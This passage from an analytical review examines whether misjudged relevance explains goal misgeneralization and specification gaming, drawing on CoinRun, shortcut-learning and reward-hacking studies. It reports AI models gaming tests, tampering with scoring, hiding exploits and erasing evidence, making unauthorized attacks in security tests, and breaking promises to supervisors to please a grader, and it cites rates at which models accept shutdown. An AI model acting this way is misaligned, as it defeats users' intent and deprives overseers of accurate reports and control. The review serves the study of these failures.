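*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a related pattern on ordinary problems. The length of the reasoning trace made little difference on questions a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as its average correct trace, or slightly shorter. Accuracy was lower with much shorter or much longer traces. A single length setting for all questions will therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

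Long reasoning may be particularly harmful on questions without a definite answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognized such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62.1% of the time under the instruction that asked for the most reasoning. On comparison questions with a definite answer, reasoning changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer eventually produces a reason to choose an answer, much as Opus 4 found a use for irrelevant numbers.

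Longer reasoning can also change answers when no distractor is present. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would 60% of the time with little or no reasoning and 47% with the most, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed little or no clear trend. An experiment on distraction therefore needs to vary reasoning length both with and without the distractor, and compare how much the answers change in each case.

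Zhang and colleagues' tests come closest to showing whether longer reasoning helps, because they compare results with and without the made-up words at each effort setting. For GPT-5.5, the newest model in these distractor experiments, the words changed average accuracy on MMLU-Pro by no more than half a point at every setting, although results on individual questions still changed. Repeating the test with hard negatives would show whether extra reasoning helps current models reject plausible but irrelevant evidence or leads them to use it.

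## Does misjudged relevance explain goal misgeneralization?

Irrelevant features can also affect what a model learns during training. The original example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

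The reward was correct throughout and the agent kept its skills, so this is goal misgeneralization and not a loss of ability. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines goal misgeneralization using two rewards. The intended reward, R, is for getting the coin, and an unintended one, R′, is for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, an R maximizer and an R′ maximizer behave alike. An agent misgeneralizes if it behaves like both of them in training but only like the R′ maximizer in new levels.

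An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of new levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that just ran and jumped to the right.

### The argument step by step

If misjudged relevance explains this behaviour, the explanation has four steps:

1. In training, an intended feature and an unintended one predict the reward equally well.
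2. The reward therefore can't favour either feature.
3. The learner's own tendencies determine which feature it comes to rely on.
4. That feature guides its behaviour in new situations, where the two features come apart.

Every training level is equally probable whether the coin or the right-hand end earns the reward, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Armstrong and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and updating on all of them would leave the odds between these two possibilities unchanged.

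Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so the preference for colour came from the learner's own tendencies.

An agent can also rely on a proxy because it is easier to learn, even when the intended feature predicts reward better. In another maze, the goal was a piece of cheese that could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner. The corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out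 of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Picking up keys had never earned a reward by itself, but it happened more often than the reward and usually led to it.

In CoinRun, the agent's two parts also relied on different features. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, had learned to value the area near the end wall. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept moving right.

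### Which features networks prefer

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

They built artificial data with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input. They then scored each network's reliance from −1, for decisions that follow only the core feature, to +1, for decisions that follow only the shortcut. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little. They therefore calculated

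shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

Wu and Xiao made the same kind of comparison between language models and a statistical learner. A network with a positive score has a worse rule than the data support, so ambiguous data can't explain its preference.

When the shortcut was amplified enough in the input, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, a bias appeared when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear networks showed little of it. An image classifier behaved the same way on images that contained a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. It favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the class better.

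*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) started from networks' predictions on test data, and the researchers worked out by hand which labels the networks had in effect learned. In real datasets, these labels were more available than the true ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because people chose the labels after seeing the predictions.

Transformers may have a particularly strong preference for simple features. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained small networks to tell whether a hidden half of a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, a task that gets harder as the string gets longer. Transformers handled noisy labels better than multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, but had trouble learning complex features even when these were highly predictive. These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the transformers also had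 about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

These networks were all trained from scratch. Pretraining changes which features are easy to extract, and this is presumably why davinci followed the sentiment of a review in its prompt rather than the final punctuation mark. We therefore can't predict which feature a language model will use by finding the one with the shortest description.

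### When the correct answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to write wrong options that reflected common mistakes, and trained models on 1,266 of these questions by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was equally likely to be A, B, C or D in one version of the training data and always A in the other. They rewarded the models for choosing the correct option and using the right format, but not for the reasoning itself.

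Two separately trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 135 new problems with shuffled options. The copy trained on shuffled options solved about 67% of them and chose A 33% of the time. The copy trained on questions whose answer was always A solved about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and chose A 99% of the time.

Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and rarely fell back on A, but size alone doesn't protect a model. Llama 3.1-8B, which is larger than several of the Qwen models, solved 82% of the problems after ordinary training. After the always-A training, it solved only 31% and chose A 94% of the time.

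Mishra and colleagues describe solving the problem and choosing A as earning the same reward, but that holds only for a model that never makes a mistake. A model that solves 67% of the problems would earn the reward for correctness 67% of the time by solving them and every time by choosing A, so the reward favours the shortcut. A model that already solves nearly everything has little to gain from switching, which may be why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut.

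The order of training could have widened the gap. The models answered with a letter alone in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the third. Few small models can solve a word problem without writing out steps, so choosing A was by far the easier way to earn a reward in the first two stages. The study doesn't include a run without the first two stages, so it can't show how much they contributed.

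The habit of choosing A spread to questions unrelated to the training. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after the always-A training and 27% after the ordinary training. The researchers also asked models to help choose a career, with "Earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The always-A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts, but never when the two options were swapped. Its answers therefore depended mostly on the order of the options, rather than on a preference for violence. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

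Mishra and colleagues then tried to remove the bias toward option A with 200 more training steps on shuffled options. This worked well for some models on mathematics, but less well on other tasks. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still picked the harmful career 70% of the time when it was option A. Someone who tested only mathematics could easily miss the remaining bias.

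### Right reasoning, wrong letter

After the always-A training, models often still reasoned correctly, which suggests that the training hadn't simply made them worse at mathematics. One problem gave the prices of three juice boxes and asked how much more box C cost than box B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then answered A.

The table shows the percentage of test problems where the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. The reasoning was assessed in two ways. A numeric check compared its last number with the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether it supported the correct solution.

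| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training | Judge, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

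The two methods give very different estimates of how common this is. The judge may flag too many answers, since it also flagged 21.7% of those from the smallest Qwen model after ordinary training, where the numeric check flagged 1.5%. But both methods show a sharp rise in the models that learned the shortcut.

The model used the right prices in its reasoning and ignored the position of the options. It failed afterwards, when it had to turn its result into an answer letter, so it is hard to call this a misjudgment of what matters in the problem.

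It isn't clear that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, because the same behaviour can be described in two ways. If a model writes A whatever the prompt contains, no feature of the prompt affects the letter, so the model relies on none of them and neglects the relevant ones. But if we treat the content of the chosen option as the output, it depends heavily on an irrelevant feature, the position of the options, as the career question showed.

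I expect that a learned habit of selection explains most of these cases, because two of the three training stages rewarded a letter that came before any reasoning. The cases would then also involve two processes that disagree, much like the actor and critic in CoinRun. If a model had instead come to believe that option A was correct, it should tend to produce reasoning in favour of A. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models rationalized A in their reasoning when the answers to the examples in the prompt were always A. Examining the internal activations of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained might distinguish between these explanations.

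### Unexpected generalization from fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also be ambiguous about what the model should learn. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated requests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to act against the user's interests.

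*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the learner's state affects which of these lessons it learns. The researchers applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others became slightly safer. The data were identical, so the difference must come from what each copy had learned before. But the direction of the effect flipped repeatedly as pretraining went on, which looks more like a fragile tendency than a settled judgment about what matters.

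*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a more consistent pattern when it compared how strongly fine-tuned models showed a behaviour in the training domain and in another domain. For a given pair of domains, the relationship was largely the same across model families and sizes, as long as fine-tuning changed all of a model's layers. Changing only the last three layers could teach the behaviour in the training domain without the unsafe transfer to the other domain. So the training method, as well as the data, affects which lesson a model learns.

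The competing lessons needn't be visible in the fine-tuning data. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) argues that many failures of instruction tuning are hard to explain by misleading correlations in that data. It proposes that the examples don't distinguish "follow the instructions" from "imitate an agreeable human". A model can only confuse the two if pretraining has already taught it what agreeable humans write, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn about walls and coins from the game itself.

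### Is the learner making a mistake?

It seems unfair to blame the learner for choosing the wrong goal when the data don't determine which goal is right. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin and the right-hand end duplicate each other, like study time in hours and in minutes, so both are weakly relevant. Nothing in those levels indicates that only the coin matters. Only someone who knows what the designers wanted, or what the later levels look like, can say that the agent chose the wrong goal.

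The yellow gem example makes the objection even more convincing. Langosco and colleagues themselves call the agent's choice goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same agent, trained the same way, would have generalized correctly.

The objection fails when the data do favour the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues' networks used a shortcut more than an ideal classifier would have, given the same data. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner in new mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Even if only 1% of the training mazes were like this, they would be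 enough to show that reaching the corner doesn't earn the reward, so these agents got something wrong by the standard of their own training.

Language models, unlike game-playing agents, also receive instructions, which make it easier to say when they are wrong. The option-A models were told to choose the correct answer, and their reasoning often identified it. Choosing A instead was therefore an error, whatever the training had rewarded, though it may not have been an error about relevance.

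Misjudged relevance explains some goal misgeneralization, mainly where a learner follows an easy proxy despite evidence against it. When the training data fits the proxy and the intended goal equally well, the learner's inductive bias still explains which one it follows, but the fault is in the data.

### Training on situations that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to include training situations where the features don't occur together. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their results by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. These situations don't need to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

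A few examples of a new kind of task aren't always enough for a model to handle it well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In that study, including a few examples of the new task didn't predict how well the reward models would handle it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare examples can fail, and propose a way to make more of them. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and 1% of mazes have it away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, while a perfect agent averages 1. If training typically ends within 0.02 of the best possible score, it can easily produce the agent that ignores the cheese.

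One proposed remedy is minimax regret training, where regret is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. The corner-seeking agent's regret averages only 0.01 over all the mazes, but it is 1 in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner. Minimax regret training therefore adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese will keep getting mazes where it scores zero.

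If the agent can see the whole maze, some strategy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε in every possible maze, and so its average regret is at most ε however the mazes change after training. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know in advance that the corner is the proxy.

In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing mazes and estimate the regret. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, simple versions of the adversary prevented misgeneralization, but ordinary training did not. The strongest version stored high-regret mazes, made edited copies of them and used exact regret values. It worked in all three games tested, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished between the goals.

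The method sometimes failed badly when regret had to be estimated. In a game with keys and chests, the researchers used the agent's highest score so far in each level as an estimate of the best possible score. Because the agent rarely did well in the revealing levels, its estimated regret there was too low, and the adversary chose those levels too rarely. The result was worse than with ordinary training. Adversaries that could only replay or slightly edit existing levels also could not help when no revealing level ever came up.

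The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations. This is easy to provide for the multiple-choice questions, because shuffling the options doesn't change which answer is right. But designers often haven't anticipated such situations, which makes it much harder to say how a model's behaviour in them should be rewarded.

Another way to determine the intended goal is to ask a person. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, compared images from 50 new CoinRun levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. A person chose between them, and the agent then trained in the new levels on the chosen reward. It got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of both candidates and 59.1% for the standard agent.

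The paper's title overstates the result by saying it solves the problem, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison also favours ACE, because the standard agent had no extra training in the new levels. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out why it works.

### Using a language model to choose the relevant features

A language model's inherited judgments about relevance might resolve ambiguities in the data. For example, a robot that has watched someone fetch an orange can't tell whether the person wants an orange, a fruit or any object. A language model can work out which of these the person wants from the request "bring me a fruit".

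In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 decide which of 29 objects and 81 colours or textures mattered for a task. For "something that holds water", the relevant objects were a pan, a bowl and a container. A program then removed everything else from the robot's view, and the robot learned by imitating 10 to 50 demonstrations. In simulation, it succeeded more often than robots that learned from the full view, and it coped better with new colours and added distractors. It did about as well as when people chose the features, which took much more of their time.

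The simulator identified every object perfectly, which a camera can't do. On a real robot, most failures came from a captioning program that couldn't describe an object properly. The method also works only for features that people can put into words. Once a feature is missing from the robot's view, the robot can't learn from any number of demonstrations that it mattered.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the language model's judgment more cautiously. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Their robot arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers described the scene. GPT-4o marked which of these numbers mattered for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Instead of deleting the rest, the researchers changed each of them at random and penalized the learned reward for responding:

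penalty = sum over irrelevant features j of |reward with feature j changed − original reward|.

If moving the person changes the reward from 0.7 to 0.4 when only the laptop should matter, the penalty is 0.3. This penalizes reliance on features that GPT-4o labels as irrelevant. But training balances the penalty against how well the reward fits the demonstrations, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh GPT-4o's labels.

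Deletion and the penalty both beat a method that only supplied the instruction when they had perfect information about which features mattered. When GPT-4o judged relevance instead, deletion did poorly, but the penalty remained robust. On average, the instruction-only method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty's results. Statsformer likewise uses the data to determine how much weight to give a language model's scores.

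GPT-4o's judgments depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Of the features it marked as relevant, 79% were relevant when the instructions were clear, but only 53% were when they were ambiguous, such as "Stay away". To resolve the ambiguity, GPT-5 compared the person's demonstration with the shortest path and inferred what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, which raised the share of correctly marked features from 53% to 71%.

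A robot can also use its uncertainty to ask better questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort features into those the robot learned well from demonstrations, those it is still uncertain about and those a language model classifies as irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, starts over on the second and assumes the third has almost no weight. It then shows a person the pairs of movements that should reduce its uncertainty most and asks which movement in each pair is better. In simulation, after five questions, the learned rewards led to results 13.0% better than a standard method's.

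In a study with 12 people, this starting point and a hint about which feature to watch both improved what the robot learned, but the robot already had the correct sorting of features. In the simulations, where it had to work out the sorting itself, it sometimes misclassified a feature as one the person had neglected and discarded good information about it. The hints also had a drawback, because answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

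If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature as irrelevant, the mistake could be harder to correct. The robot asks about what it is uncertain of, so it would have little reason to ask about that feature.

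## Does misjudged relevance explain specification gaming?

Suppose a company asks a language model for a function that returns the number of days in any month, following the real calendar. The company supplies ten tests, but one wrongly requires the answer 28 for February 2024, which was in a leap year. A correct function fails that test, but a model can pass all ten by adding a line that returns 28 for that one month. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying a literal instruction, test or reward while defeating its purpose. Gaming a reward is called reward hacking, though many researchers use that term for all specification gaming.

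The extra line could have three causes:

- The reward in training may have counted passed tests, so the model learned to pass them whether or not they were right.
- The model may have misunderstood the request and taken the tests as the best guide to what the company wants. Perhaps the company's billing system ignores leap days.
- The model may have recognized that the company wants the real calendar and added the line anyway.

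Specification gaming comes from misjudged relevance only when the model misunderstands the request, giving the wrong part of it too much weight. A faulty reward explains how a model acquired the habit, and it can lead to gaming with or without a misunderstanding. A model trained to pass tests may come to treat passing them as what people want, or it may correctly identify what people want and still aim only to pass the tests.

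### Rewards that track the wrong feature

If the reward is the share of tests passed, the correct function earns 0.9 and the function with the extra line earns 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the extra line more likely. The misjudgment is in the reward, which counts passing tests as correct code. The reward had no such error in the training where the right option was always A.

Reward models can make similar mistakes. They learn from people's choices between responses, and can learn to reward any feature that correlates with those choices. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct fix and 0.2 points for each paragraph of explanation. A wrong fix with six paragraphs of explanation would score 1.2, more than the 1 point for a correct fix with none. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training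 with a reward model. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that reward models sometimes scored a convincing response that agreed with a user's mistake above a correct one. Current reward models may do better or worse.

In a more recent case, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, as Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used some of their responses to train later models, which spread the behavior. Nothing suggests that the models thought users were asking about goblins.

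Rogero also includes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. But the classifier's labels were correct, and the hospital was merely correlated with the disease, so this example has more in common with CoinRun than with the faulty test.

Rewards also seem to affect how models behave in tasks they weren't trained on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open-weight models. The second model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning on reasoning. Across eight settings, such as coding, sales and customer service, the second model gamed the task 32% to 170% more often than the first. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger increase in coding fits the idea that training on automatically checked code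 teaches models to satisfy checks. But some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training data to see whether it had rewarded gaming.

An experiment at Anthropic gives better evidence about cause. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the original model never made unauthorized attacks, but the trained model made them to obtain the answers. The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader (a program or model that scores the work). Because Anthropic deliberately used exploitable environments, the experiment shows what faulty rewards can do, but not how much they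 have affected released models.

### Asking whether the conduct matched the intent

The simplest way to tell whether a model misunderstood a task or knowingly departed from it is to ask the model. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tried this with OpenAI's o3. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which o3 tampered with the scoring of programming tasks or retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already computed. This happened in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task.

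After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR concluded that models like o3 understand what users want but seem misaligned with it. All ten answers concern the same plan, however, so they don't show that o3 would judge most of its plans this way. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its conduct had matched the user's intent.

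The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found more disagreement in 2026, when it asked models about their conduct in security tests that involved breaking into a simulated system within set limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. They often called it allowed, which AISI thinks could reflect misunderstanding. That explanation is plausible when the task is to hack one machine and hacking another is cheating, but much less so for a function that has to follow the calendar.

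A model's answers after a task are weak evidence of what happened during it, even setting aside whether models report on themselves accurately. The question draws the model's attention to the plan and the user's intention, but while writing the code, the model was processing failed tests and error messages. It may recognize the problem only when asked, just as a writer may notice an obvious mistake only when someone points to the sentence. Conversely, a model that says its conduct was fine may have known that it wasn't.

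Evidence produced while a model is acting avoids this problem. AISI found reasoning traces in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Attempts to hide an exploit are also hard to explain as misunderstanding, because a model that thought the user wanted the exploit would have no reason to hide it. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an article about a 2026 METR report, describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence.

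Researchers can also look for such recognition in a model's internal activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes from interpretability analyses that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. For those actions, this answers the objection about hindsight. But reckless actions only partly overlap with gaming a test, and finding this awareness in the activations doesn't show how it affected the model's choice.

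### Stating the intent more plainly

A better test is to change the request before the model acts. The company could add, "The function must follow the real calendar, even if that makes a test fail." If the model had misunderstood the request, it should now leave out the extra line of code. If it already knew what the company wanted, the instruction should have less effect because it adds no new information.

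Suppose misunderstanding causes a share m of the gaming, and a plain statement removes all of that. The statement may also deter a share d of the gaming that was done knowingly. If the original rate is r, the new rate is

r × (1 − m) × (1 − d).

With an original rate of 80%, m = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the new rate is 32%, a proportional drop of 60%. In general, the proportional drop is m + d(1 − m), which is at least m. The drop is therefore an upper limit on the share of gaming that misunderstanding explains. Even a large drop doesn't set a lower limit, because deterrence alone could produce it.

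METR ran o3 20 times with each of five versions of one task and counted how often its first response contained a plan to game the task. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added to the task | Runs with a plan to game it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve it the way its designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

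With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. If the true rate stayed at 80%, 14 or fewer of 20 runs would contain such a plan about a fifth of the time. But the sample is large enough to rule out misunderstanding as a major cause. If misunderstanding had caused half of the gaming, a clear statement should have lowered the rate to 40% or less, and at 40% the chance of 14 or more such runs is below 1%. So on this task, o3 mostly did not mistake its plan for what the designer wanted, or at least went ahead when told otherwise.

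Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got a very different result on some tasks. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written specification, much like the February test. A solution can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate directly measures gaming. One set has 103 problems that each need a single function, and another has 349 from real software projects with many files.

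The models received one of four wordings of the instructions for the single-function problems. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, though no solution could do both. The second loosest left out the demand to pass the tests. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to pass it. GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the problems under each of the two loosest wordings. Under the strictest, the rate was 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

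On the larger projects, a similar change of wording had a much smaller effect. GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%.

Anthropic has run a comparable test on newer models. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking*, an instruction against gaming lowered the gaming rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

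The table works out the ceiling on misunderstanding from each of these comparisons.

| Model and task | Original or looser wording | Stricter wording | Most that misunderstanding could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single functions | 92% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| GPT-5, larger projects | 66% | 54% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
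| o3, METR's research task | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, larger projects | 55% | 50% | 9% |

These ceilings are rough because each rate has sampling error. They also hold only if the instruction never encourages gaming, and a warning against cheating could draw the model's attention to cheating as an option.

The strictest wording, under which GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% to 1%, stated the intent, forbade the exploit and gave the model something else to do. The drop therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 had misunderstood the task. Having an alternative can matter a great deal. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the larger projects by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option helped much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The original instructions had already told the models to stop at a flawed test, so the option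 added little about what the user wanted. But it meant that a model no longer had to continue through a fixed number of turns while receiving messages about its failures.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found uneven effects across their settings. Telling models not to use a specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in a sales task, where a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. The same approach made only a marginal difference in coding tasks with one incorrect test. Perhaps the rules about valid sales were easier to misread, but the instruction named the exact exploit, so it may simply have worked better as a prohibition in the sales task.

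They also varied the amount of reasoning. If gaming came from a hasty reading of the request, more reasoning should reduce it. All six models gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. This is weak evidence against hasty misreading as the main cause.

### A rule with a loophole

The best example of misunderstanding is a customer service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply an airline's policy against changing basic economy bookings. The model upgraded the customer to another cabin, then changed the flights. The test counted this as a failure, but Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025).

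According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in the post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic then rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the behaviour disappeared. The original policy could reasonably mean that customers must pay for a better ticket before changing it, which many real airlines would gladly allow. Under that reading, the model had served both the customer and the airline.

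Even this result has another explanation, because the new wording both stated the policy's purpose and closed the loophole. A model that had already inferred the purpose but followed only the letter of the policy would also have stopped using the loophole. To distinguish the two explanations, Anthropic could have stated why the airline restricts changes but not mentioned indirect ones. A model that follows the purpose could then infer that the upgrade defeats it.

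### Misunderstandings that an instruction leaves in place

The ceilings also hold only if a plain statement removes every misunderstanding. But a model told to put the specification before the tests still has to notice that they conflict. That is easy in a ten-line task about the calendar, but in a project with hundreds of files, a model could fully accept the instruction and still not recognize that a test is wrong.

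In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a database program was supposed to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated names to take priority over the new ones. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that it was preserving backward compatibility, meaning that older programs would keep working. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. The researchers say it is unclear whether Claude made up a justification or misunderstood the task. Backward compatibility is a common and legitimate reason to keep old names, so a model could easily have learned to expect it.

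A model may also lose track of an instruction. METR left one task out of some of its results because it couldn't tell whether models were gaming the task or had forgotten a restriction. The task allowed only a small set of operations, but models often used others, and the scoring program didn't always catch them. Forgetting the restriction would be a failure of relevance, since the model neglected a relevant instruction, but it wouldn't mean the model had misunderstood the user's purpose.

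Both problems are more likely in long tasks, so the ceilings of 18% and 9% for larger projects could be too low. METR's result is harder to explain by either problem, because METR measured the model's first response, soon after the instruction.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be ambiguous, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely games the task. This shows that a model can find the intended reading, but not that the other models found it and ignored it.

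### What the model expects to be rewarded

An instruction can also change what a model expects a grader to reward. From "Please do not cheat", a model can infer what the user wants, but also that someone will check for cheating. If it then stops cheating, it may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have concluded that cheating would now lower its score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how much such expectations matter. They used versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

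Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership's preference was always the opposite of the grader's. The choice was often explicit in the model's reasoning traces. Late in this training, the model therefore acted mainly on what it expected to be rewarded, and it could go against its developers' wishes even when it understood them.

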